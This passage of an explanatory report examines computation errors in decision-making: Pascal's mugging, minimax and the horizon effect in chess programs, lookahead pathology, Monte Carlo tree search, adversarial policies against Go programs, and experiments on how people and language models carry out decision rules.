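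### The chance that the calculation is wrong

An agent may also get a finite answer from an argument that contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study expert reports that give a disaster a tiny probability. Such a report gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

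P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The mistake can also lie in the model. American scientists predicted that a nuclear test in 1954 would yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

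Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of failing. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

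Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they see no good argument for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the collider's black-hole analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw, an overall probability that low would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 10⁻³⁶.

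One objection is that an unknown mistake could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated probability is close to zero, it can hardly fall any further. Independent arguments for the same conclusion make it more reliable, because they would all have to fail to leave it unsupported. CERN's analysis had three, covering whether black holes would evaporate, whether they could lose their electric charge, and how fast they could absorb matter.

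The formula doesn't set the same minimum probability for every claim, so a mugger can't use it to show that very low probabilities are never justified. A person can rightly put the chance that a particular lottery ticket wins at one in 100 million. If her reasons for disbelieving the mugger contain a mistake, his story is still only one of countless things that might be true instead, so she can give it a very low probability in that case too.

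### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy, which de Blanc suggests, is to bound the utility function. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, the offer from Bostrom's mugger has an expected value of at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. For a program with a probability floor, the maximum must also be low enough that multiplying it by the floor gives less than the value of the wallet. But a bounded agent becomes timid near its maximum. Offered 900,000 happy days for certain, it would refuse an 89% chance of any greater number, however large, because that chance is worth at most 890,000 happy days to it.

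Another remedy, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. It would count a 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal accident, but ignore the same risk if it were listed as 20 causes with a probability of 1 in 2 million each. It would also ignore the yearly risk of a large asteroid impact, which experts put at about 1 in a billion.

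People who replied to Yudkowsky, including the economist Robin Hanson, discussed giving lower prior probabilities to claims that involve more people. If the probability falls faster than the number of people rises, bigger threats become less worrying. De Blanc's theorem also may not apply to such a prior, because the prior need not have a computable lower limit. But it can make an agent almost impossible to convince. If the agent starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that it can affect 10³⁰ people, evidence that favours the claim by a million to one raises this only to 10⁻²⁴. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that take a lot of computation instead, but this would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

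Shrinkage has a similar effect without a special penalty for size. For this reason, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued in 2011 against taking expected values literally. Suppose the prior for an offer's value averages 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and the typical error in a stranger's claim is as large as the claim itself. Smith and Winkler's formula then shrinks a claim of 100 to 50, one of 1,000 to 9.9, and one of a million to 0.01, so the estimated value falls as the claim grows beyond 100. This result depends on the bell-shaped prior, which makes huge values extraordinarily unlikely. With a prior that allows more extreme values, the mugger's offer may again appear worth accepting.

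Some philosophers take seriously the view that paying the mugger is correct, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard that view is to avoid. Suppose someone is guaranteed a prize and can repeatedly swap it for one that is ten times as good but 99.9% as likely. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 30,000 of them she has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of an unimaginably large prize. To avoid this, she must at some point refuse a vastly better prize because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off. Such gambles can also arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

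The swaps make a good case for accepting some long odds when the possible outcomes are limited and their probabilities are well founded. The case for paying Yudkowsky's stranger is weaker because it multiplies one enormous payoff by its probability and leaves out the other hypotheses. An agent with unbounded, computable utilities and a universal prior must sum over all hypotheses, and by de Blanc's theorem that sum doesn't converge. Such an agent therefore cannot use expected utility to justify either paying or refusing.

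## Experiments with game-playing and planning programs

Board games such as chess and Go make computation errors easy to study. The rules determine what counts as winning and the true value of every position, and both players see the whole board. If a program that knows the rules fails to win from a winning position, the fault must lie in its calculation. Researchers can also run the same game thousands of times and change one part of the program at a time. Many of the programs in these experiments were far weaker than today's, so the experiments are useful mainly for showing the kinds of mistake the programs made.

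### Minimax

The rule for perfect play in such games is called minimax. A player assumes her opponent will choose the reply that is worst for her, and picks the move whose worst reply leaves her best off. Suppose White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and the numbers measure how good each result is for White.

| White's move | Result after Black's first reply | Result after Black's second reply | Minimax value | Average |
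|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

White should choose B. In a longer game, the calculation starts from the final positions and works backwards, taking the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

Minimax gives the same answer as expected utility when a player is certain that her opponent will reply perfectly. If Black picked replies at random, White would do better with A, and her certainty would be an input error.

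Chess programs, like Shannon's practical ones, score the positions a few moves ahead and apply minimax as if the scores were exact. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, written in the 1980s), Abramson points out that this calculates the minimax of estimates rather than an estimate of the minimax value, and the two generally differ. The highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high, as in the optimizer's curse, and the lowest is usually too low. Abramson adds that the method still worked well in practice.

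### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth may find that it will lose a piece within that depth, and then make sacrifices that only delay the loss until just beyond it. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

Programs of that time already used quiescence search, which went a little beyond their fixed depth by following captures until the position settled. Without it, a program might end its search just after its queen took a defended rook, and count the rook as a gain without accounting for the opponent's capture of the queen in reply.

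Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, works through a position in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop. White's program looks three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and then considers only captures. A pawn is usually worth 1 point, a bishop or knight 3 and a rook 5. For simplicity, the count here leaves out a pawn that White could take in return for the bishop.

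1. The program first considers retreating the bishop. Black then advances another pawn and traps it. This happens within three moves, so the program correctly expects to lose 3 points.
2. It then considers advancing a pawn to attack Black's knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. The three moves are now used up. Black's trapping move isn't a capture, so the quiescence search leaves it out, and the program expects to lose only 1 point. It advances the pawn.
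3. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop is still in danger. The program now finds that it can take a black bishop with its rook, let Black recapture, and then retreat its own bishop. This appears to cost 2 points instead of 3, so it gives up the rook.
4. Black traps the bishop anyway. White has lost 6 points instead of 3.

Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clear lead into a hopeless position.

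Human opponents learned to exploit the weakness. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes a lost position that White could save against a popular chess computer of the day. Black had a trapped knight. If White took it, the computer would have nothing left to protect and would bring its king forward and win. White therefore kept threatening the knight without taking it. The computer gave away two pawns to delay the capture, and White then took the knight and drew. In another of Friedel's positions, Black could win by giving up a rook, but many programs lost four pawns trying to protect it and only drew. Today's programs find a forced checkmate in that position in a second or two.

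Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a benefit too early because a better version of it lies beyond the program's search depth. In his example, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. A program searching three moves ahead pushes the pawn at once, because this forces Black to give up a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves would have prevented that trade and guaranteed White a new queen.

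One early remedy, by the programmer Richard Greenblatt, was to extend the program's top-ranked line by two moves and check that the advantage remained. In Berliner's position, this would reveal that the bishop is still in danger. But this check only detects threats that take a single move to carry out, and Berliner argued that moving the horizon could never remove the problem.

He also concluded, more generally, that the standard method was close to its limit, which turned out to be wrong. He inferred this because chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, when the best were slightly below the median human tournament player. His own program, which searched fewer moves more deeply, solved many tactical problems but played complete games poorly. Later programs beat the world's best players largely through faster hardware and deeper minimax search. The horizon effect was a real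 computation error, but pushing the horizon far away was enough for most practical purposes.

### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

In some games, a program that looks further ahead can choose worse moves. Donald Beal and Dana Nau found this around 1980 and showed that minimax can amplify the errors in a program's scores. The effect became known as lookahead pathology.

A simple model shows how it happens. Suppose every position offers two moves, the game has no draws, and the final results are independent of each other. Call a position won if the player whose turn it is can force a win. She can do so if at least one of her moves leaves her opponent in a lost position. If q is the share of won positions at one level of the tree, the share one level higher is therefore

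1 − q²

because a position is lost only when both moves give the opponent a won position. The share stays the same from level to level only if q is about 0.618. With any other share, long games become almost entirely one-sided, so take 61.8% of positions as won and 38.2% as lost.

Now suppose the program judges a small fraction a of lost positions to be won, and a small fraction b of won positions to be lost. One level higher, the errors are as follows:

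- Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program wrongly judges the position to be won if it misjudges either of them, so the new a is about 2b.
- About 76% of won positions have only one winning move. The program misses the win if it misjudges the position after that move, so the new b is about 0.76a. (If both moves win, it would have to misjudge both, which is much rarer.)

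After two levels, each kind of error has grown by a factor of 2 × 0.764 = 1.53, or about 1.24 per level. If both errors start at 1%, they reach 1.5% after two levels and over 7% after ten.

Deeper search can still help if the scores are more accurate for later positions, but they have to improve by at least the same factor. Abramson reports that Judea Pearl derived a condition in 1983 requiring an improvement of more than 50% per level. This agrees with the calculation above if a level means one move by each player.

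In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) tested the idea on a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The game starts with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second cuts the rest horizontally and discards half of that, and so on until one square remains. If it contains a one, whoever moved last wins. The program scores a position by counting the ones.

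Nau calculated how often the program picks the right move when one move wins and the other loses. He then simulated a second version of the game in which neighbouring squares tend to have the same value. The table gives the results with 14 moves left to play.

| Moves the program looks ahead | Right choices, independent squares | Right choices, related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
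| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

With independent squares, a program that looked 12 moves ahead did no better than chance. Looking 13 moves ahead made it perfect, because counting the ones never misjudges a position with a single move left. Nau stresses that the pathology occurs even though the count becomes much more accurate as the end approaches. He confirmed the calculated figures to within 4% by simulating 3,200 games of each length. He could not extend the calculation beyond 15 moves because the computer crashed after about 48 hours on the 16-move case.

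### Why chess programs usually escape

Nau's second column suggests one reason deeper search helps in chess. To create related squares, he gave each branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random, and put a one in a final square if the values on the path to it had a positive sum. Final squares that share most of their path therefore tend to match. Similarly, in chess, a player with a strong position usually has several good moves.

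In the simple model, let s be the share of won positions with only one winning move. Every two levels of search multiply small errors by about 2s. With independent results, s is 0.76 and errors grow. If s were 0.3, they would shrink by 40% every two levels, because a player with two winning moves can misjudge one and still play the other. In this model, deeper search amplifies small errors only if more than half of won positions have a single winning move.

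Another reason, Pearl suggested, is that many chess games end early, so a deeper search reaches more positions with known results, which researchers call traps. Suppose 5% of the positions at every level have exact values and are won or lost in the same proportions as the rest. Small errors then grow by a factor of about 5.0 over ten levels, compared with 8.3 if no positions had exact values. If 19% had exact values, errors would stop growing.

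Abramson tested this on Pearl's board-splitting game, in which the real results all come at the end. He wrote a second scoring rule that counted ones, as the first did, but also recognised some positions as certain wins or losses, such as a board with a complete row of ones. In each experiment, the computer played 100 random games between a program that saw only its next moves and one that looked further ahead. In every case where counting alone made deeper search worse, the new rule did not. The new rule also played better in a smaller game where counting was not pathological, winning 90 of 100 games at the greatest depth, compared with 66 for counting alone. This is good evidence that recognising decided positions helps in this game, but Abramson acknowledges that no number of such trials can prove that a scoring rule is never pathological.

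A later study, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together. According to a summary in Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, it found that deeper search hurts most when three conditions hold:

- Each position offers many moves.
- Nearby positions have unrelated values.
- The scoring rule can give only a few different scores.

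The last condition matters because a coarse rule produces many ties, which the program has to break at random. The study found pathology in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

Programs that search without an opponent can have the same problem. *Thinking Too Much* reports that pathology is a practical problem, not just a theoretical one, in pathfinding, where a program plans a route across a map. The proposed cures partly conflict. One researcher showed that heuristics prevent pathology if they never overestimate the remaining distance and their estimates are consistent from step to step. Others found that in a sliding-tile puzzle, heuristics that overestimate the distance prevent it.

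### Search by sampling

Monte Carlo tree search, which first became prominent in computer Go, explores one line of play at a time instead of examining every move to a fixed depth. It follows each line from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't seen before. It then estimates that position's value, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the line.

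The most widely used version, UCT, decides which line to follow by choosing the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × √(ln n / m)

where n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 visits, move A has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries and move B has 0.5 from 20. With c = 0.5, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.74, so the program tries B again. With c = 0.1, it would stay with A.

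In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the best move. But a year later Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that, in the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

UCT's averages can hide a single strong reply. Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman argued in 2010 that UCT tends to misjudge shallow traps, positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. (These differ from Pearl's traps, which are any positions with known results.) Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 lose for the opponent and one wins at once. After the program has tried each reply once, the move averages 97% and looks better than a safe alternative worth 60%. A minimax search two moves deep would reject the move immediately, but UCT has to sample the winning reply 20 times before the average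 falls below 60%. If the forced win takes several moves, the program must discover the right reply at each stage, and the delay multiplies.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can also get worse with more search. They built artificial games in which every position is won or lost. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. At γ = 1, every won position has only one winning move.

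Their main theorem is that UCT can fail in such a game even if it is given the exact value of every position it visits. The reason is easiest to see with two moves per position and γ = 1. It is White's turn, and White has one winning move and one losing move. The table shows how many of the later positions are wins for White.

| Depth | White's wins after the winning move | White's wins after the losing move |
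|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 66.6% |

The gap halves at every level. A minimax search would still choose correctly at any depth, because it assumes the best reply to each move. But if UCT explores evenly, its averages come mostly from the deepest positions, which are the most numerous. The averaging loses the perfect information the program started with, and the two moves look almost the same.

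The theorem applies only to extreme settings. For a search of 100 positions, c would have to be at least about 330. The experiments are more worrying because the same effect appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. To imitate real scoring errors, they drew the scores from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish produces for winning and losing positions. At γ = 1, more search eventually made UCT worse under every combination. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions offered many moves and the program explored widely. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax search had similar trouble, particularly when γ was 0.7 or higher.

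Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. This doesn't show that UCT plays chess worse with more time, because the measurement treats Stockfish's deep-search evaluation as the truth and ignores draws. Some of the "losing" moves may therefore only change a slightly favourable score into a slightly unfavourable one. Rates in real chess also vary during the game. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the problem occurs in practical applications, and advise users to plot a program's performance against its search time.

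### An approximation of AIXI

Sampling also made it possible to build a working approximation of AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every program that could be generating its experience. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) states that nobody knew before this whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), which gives a fuller account, describes the agent as the first computationally feasible approximation.

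According to *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), the agent replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search and AIXI's mixture of all programs with context tree weighting. Context tree weighting is a data compression method that the designers adapted to an agent's actions and percepts.

Context tree weighting predicts the next binary digit from the last few digits. One model might use only the last digit, while another might use the last digit if it is 1 and the last three if it is 0. If the models can look back at most five digits, there are 458,330 of them. The method calculates a weighted average of all their predictions, giving simpler models more weight, but has to update only six sets of counts for each new digit. An agent can rarely average exactly over so many hypotheses with so little computation, and it can do so here because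 the models share most of their parts.

Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results in various environments with chance and hidden information. This partly answers the critics of unbounded analysis, since the designers started from an incomputable ideal and produced a program that runs. But to do so they gave up AIXI's most distinctive feature, the ability to learn any computable pattern. Suppose the agent earns rewards by predicting a series of digits in which the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and so on are 1 and all the others are 0. A short program can generate this series, so AIXI would learn to predict it. An agent that looks back a fixed number of digits cannot learn the pattern, however much experience or planning time it has, because once the gaps between the ones are long enough, its recent history no longer shows when the next 1 is due. None of the models in its mixture describes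 the true world, so the approximation has replaced a problem of computation with an input error.

In the 2022 work, the models can use logical statements about the agent's history instead of raw digits, which makes it easier for designers to add background knowledge. This should help when the designer knows which features matter, but it also makes the agent depend more on that knowledge.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

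By the 2020s, Go programs that combined neural networks with tree search played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, running at superhuman settings. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, in which KataGo misjudged whether certain surrounded groups of stones were safe.

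The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat these programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained on games against such an opponent.

Like the sacrifices of the 1970s chess programs, these were computation errors, since the rules of Go determine which groups are safe. But the older programs made their mistakes often enough for any strong player to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program wins 99% of its ordinary games, and the position it misjudges arises by chance in one game in 10,000. Even if the program always loses from that position, its win rate falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. An opponent who can bring about the position on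 purpose will still win nearly every time, so a program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst mistakes.

### From closed games to open environments

The features that make board games useful for experiments also limit what the experiments can show. Hammond contrasts puzzles such as sudoku and Rubik's cube, where the challenge is to find a perfect solution to a well-defined problem, with typical decisions, where later events may expose possibilities that the agent's model left out. A chess program may be unable to search all the legal moves, but it can always list them, and no new kind of piece will appear during the game. Experiments in such games therefore reveal almost nothing about how an agent copes when its list of options, or its model of their consequences, is wrong.

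Games with hidden information are an intermediate case. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program that reached 33rd place in the world at Pokémon, in which players choose their moves without knowing everything about the other side's team. For each further turn it looks ahead, the program has to guess the opponent's decision, the opposing creatures' hidden properties and the outcome of random events. Its designers concluded that looking too far ahead made its choices worse, but that it still had to look ahead to some extent.

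They call this game tree pathology, but the cause differs from the one in Pearl's game, where the program followed the rules exactly but misjudged the positions at the end of its search. In Pokémon, the search itself may follow a course of events that will never happen. If, for example, all the program's guesses about a turn are right half the time, a line of play four turns long is right only about 6% of the time. The program could instead weigh every possibility by its probability, but the number of lines to search would grow much faster, and the probabilities might also be wrong.

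Testing is also harder outside closed games. Nguyen and Ramanujan could recognise pathology because they had fixed the correct move in each of their games in advance. For most practical decisions nobody knows the best choice even afterwards, so a designer can only measure how an agent's results change with computing time in the situations tried so far. Even in Go, where the rules are fixed, the programs had played enormous numbers of games before anyone found the positions that defeated them.

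## Experiments on people and language models

Researchers can read a chess program's code, but with people and language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), they usually have to infer the decision procedure from the answers. The same bad choice may come from a shortcut that saves effort or from a slip in carrying out a sound method. Experiments on people have mostly looked for shortcuts, while the experiments on language models discussed here looked mainly for slips.

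### Deciding from a few samples

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially if the second came three weeks later. This suggests that the first guess hadn't used everything the person knew. Vul and Pashler concluded that people answer by sampling from a range of values they find plausible.

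Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, considered whether it could be sensible to decide from so few samples. Their main argument is a calculation. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and its beliefs correctly give one of them a probability p of being right. The agent can't read p directly. It can only draw samples, each of which favours that option with probability p, and follow the majority. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an odd number of samples k gives the right choice with an average probability of

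3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2))

The table applies this formula, taking the time needed for one sample as the unit.

| Samples per decision | Right choices | Right choices in 10,000 units, if acting takes 10 | Right choices in 10,000 units, if acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 606 | 66 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 538 | 68 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 476 | 68 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 67 | 37 |

Unlimited sampling would raise the share of right choices to only 75%. One sample therefore beats three whenever acting takes less than 39 times as long as drawing one sample.

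An agent that decides from a single sample also matches its choices to the odds, as people did in Simon's symbol-guessing task. Behaviour that looks like a rule error could therefore be a way of using accurate beliefs with little computation. But this defence works better for a stream of different decisions than for Simon's task, because there a person could work out once that she should always predict the more common symbol and then do so without further thought.

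### Stopping an adjustment early

In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. One explanation is that people start from the number they saw, adjust towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon.

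Stopping early can be the right policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person starts from an anchor 100 units from the truth, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and she loses one point for each unit of error in her final estimate. If she also loses ten points for each adjustment, her total loss is 45 points after two adjustments, 42.5 after three and 46.25 after four. She should stop after three, with her estimate still 12.5 units too close to the anchor. If she loses only one point for each adjustment, she should make six, which leaves an error of about 1.6. The value of a computation is defined by the same comparison of benefit and penalty.

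Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*. In an estimation task, they controlled what participants knew and separately varied the cost of time and the cost of error. Participants could spend as long as they liked on each estimate. In two experiments, participants adjusted less from the anchor when the cost of time was higher and more when the cost of error was higher. This happened whether they generated the anchor themselves or the experimenters provided it.

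These results are good evidence that effort affects how far people adjust. They don't explain why anyone should start from a number on a wheel of fortune, which has nothing to do with the United Nations. Someone who started from her own rough guess might reach a better answer with the same number of adjustments. A person can stop adjusting at the right time and still have been wrong to start where she did.

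### Cutting off a plan at a large loss

A person planning several moves ahead can save effort by ignoring some sequences, as chess programs do when they prune a search. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied how people prune. Its 46 participants moved through a network of six locations, with two possible moves from each. Every move won or lost a known amount, and participants had to plan up to eight moves ahead, with 256 possible sequences at that length.

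The payoffs included a gain of 140, small gains and losses of 20, and one large loss. The large loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the participant's group. To see why this matters, compare two routes built from these payoffs:

| Size of the large loss | Large loss, then +140 | −20, then +20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | +70 | 0 |
| 100 | +40 | 0 |
| 140 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who stops evaluating a route at the large loss never counts the gain of 140 that follows. She ends up no worse off if the loss is 140, but 70 worse off if it is 70.

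Huys and colleagues fitted models with one probability that participants would stop their evaluation after a large loss and another that they would stop elsewhere. Participants were more likely to stop after a large loss, even in the group where this harmed their results most. Ordinary loss aversion, in which people give losses extra weight, did not fully explain the pattern. Participants with more subclinical symptoms of low mood tended to prune more.

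A person who weighed the effort of each computation against its benefit should have pruned less when pruning led to worse results. Huys and colleagues instead describe the pruning as a reflex that large losses trigger. The reflex might still be useful on average outside the laboratory, where the best plan seldom starts with a disastrous step. Thorstad's defence of heuristics would then apply to the reflex, but not to the choices it produced in this experiment.

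### Watching people plan

Huys and colleagues had to infer from people's moves which routes they had considered. In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) observed more of the planning process. Participants planned a route through a network whose payoffs were hidden. They could click on a location to reveal its payoff, but each click had a cost. The researchers recorded which locations participants inspected, in what order, and when they stopped.

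Because clicks stand in for steps of thought, the researchers could calculate the best clicking strategy by treating planning as a metareasoning problem. The best strategy depends on where the large payoffs are. If, for example, early payoffs range from −1 to 1 and final payoffs from −10 to 10, a planner should look at the ends of the routes first. If all the payoffs vary equally, starting nearby and following the most promising route can make more sense.

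Callaway and colleagues found that familiar heuristics, such as always exploring the best-looking route next, were nearly optimal in some networks but not in others. People changed their strategy to suit the network. The optimal model described their planning better than any single heuristic did, though people departed from it systematically. The researchers suggest that these departures may come from further mental limits that the model leaves out.

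This is stronger evidence that people use effort sensibly than good final choices would be, because the researchers could compare each step with the optimal one. But clicking to reveal a payoff on a screen is different from thinking, because someone planning in her head has to remember or imagine the payoff and may get it wrong.

### Rival accounts of the same behaviour

To classify an error, a researcher has to decide which parts of a person count as her preferences and which carry out the decision. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that different answers can fit the same behaviour equally well.

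In her example, a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices that the menu offers Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and now leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Adding a dish she won't order has reversed her choice between the other two. Experiments have documented various reversals like this, which no one who always chose by a fixed ranking would make.

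In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed that the diner has a fixed ranking but can consult it only through noisy samples. If she discovers that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish, that is evidence that they are good. Suppose she knows that eggplant is worth 0.3 to her, and her uncertainty about the value of each of two noodle dishes is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Once she senses that Xi'an noodles are the better of the two, her estimate of their value rises to 0.56, so she should switch from eggplant to the noodles. Aronowitz calls this a structural model because it places a barrier inside the agent between her preferences and her decisions.

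In 2016, Icard suggested that a person's degrees of belief are her dispositions to draw certain samples. He compared this to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores the curve. Aronowitz extends the idea to preferences and calls the result a dispositional model. It uses the same mathematics as the structural model and predicts the same choices.

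The two models still differ on the diner. In the structural model, her preferences are consistent, but she may act against them because she can't read them accurately. In the dispositional model, her choices always reflect her preferences, but they may not form a consistent ranking. In this report's terms, a bad choice would be a computation error in the structural model and an input error in the dispositional one.

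Aronowitz considers three ways to decide between the models and finds problems with each:

- **Ideal decision theory.** The theory evaluates choices and is indifferent to the machinery behind them. Researchers could favour whichever model makes people more rational, but how rational people are is one of the questions they want to answer.
- **Evidence from the brain.** Before looking for preferences in the brain, researchers need to know what would count as one, and neither decision theory nor brain scans can tell them.
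- **Simplicity.** This helps in extreme cases. A hidden ranking explains little if behaviour is chaotic, and a disposition to sample adds little if behaviour is perfectly consistent. Human choices seem to lie somewhere in between.

She suggests that the solution will require new norms designed for imperfect agents, about matters such as efficiency, partial coherence and learning.

One possible reply uses Icard's point that the payoffs used to judge an agent can come from outside it. An experimenter can then measure how much a participant loses without locating her preferences. This protects much of the work on planning, where the researchers chose the payoff amounts. But it doesn't answer Aronowitz's question, because measuring the loss doesn't identify the part at fault. Giving the diner longer to think wouldn't help either, because both models predict that the extra time would have the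 same effect.

### Stating a rule and following it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another source of evidence. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compared this reasoning with the action that followed. The tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards.

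They told Gemma2 27B, a Google model released in 2024, to follow a standard algorithm called UCB, the basis of the UCT method described earlier. The model had to write down the algorithm, calculate a score for each option and choose the highest-scoring one. As in UCT, rarely tried options get a bonus. An untried option has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every option once before repeating any.

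Over 64 problems of 50 steps each, the model's calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. When they were correct, the model still chose the option that UCB recommended in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it greedily chose the best option it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. Elsewhere, their paper gives the figures as 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy choices.

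In one answer reproduced in the paper, the model gave the untried buttons infinite scores and wrote that it would explore them later. It then named the green button, with a score of 1.47, as the highest and pressed it. The action matched the written conclusion, so the mistake came earlier, when the model failed to pick the highest score from its own list. In this case, "knowing" means only that the scores were right.

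In a related test with 20 options, the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward over 50 steps than UCB did, because UCB has to use 20 steps to try every option once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short test. A greedy choice can therefore be a reasonable way to earn rewards, but here it still violated the rule the model had been told to follow.

When the researchers forced the models to try every option at the start, Gemma2 27B nearly matched UCB. This suggests that it could choose well once it had seen the options' rewards, and that its main weakness was exploring too little. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, instead tended to repeat any action that appeared many times in its record of past choices. It did so up to 96% of the time, even when the reward was low, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

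### Carrying out a plan over many steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to plan. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model had all the knowledge and instructions it needed, any failure must have come from carrying out the instructions.

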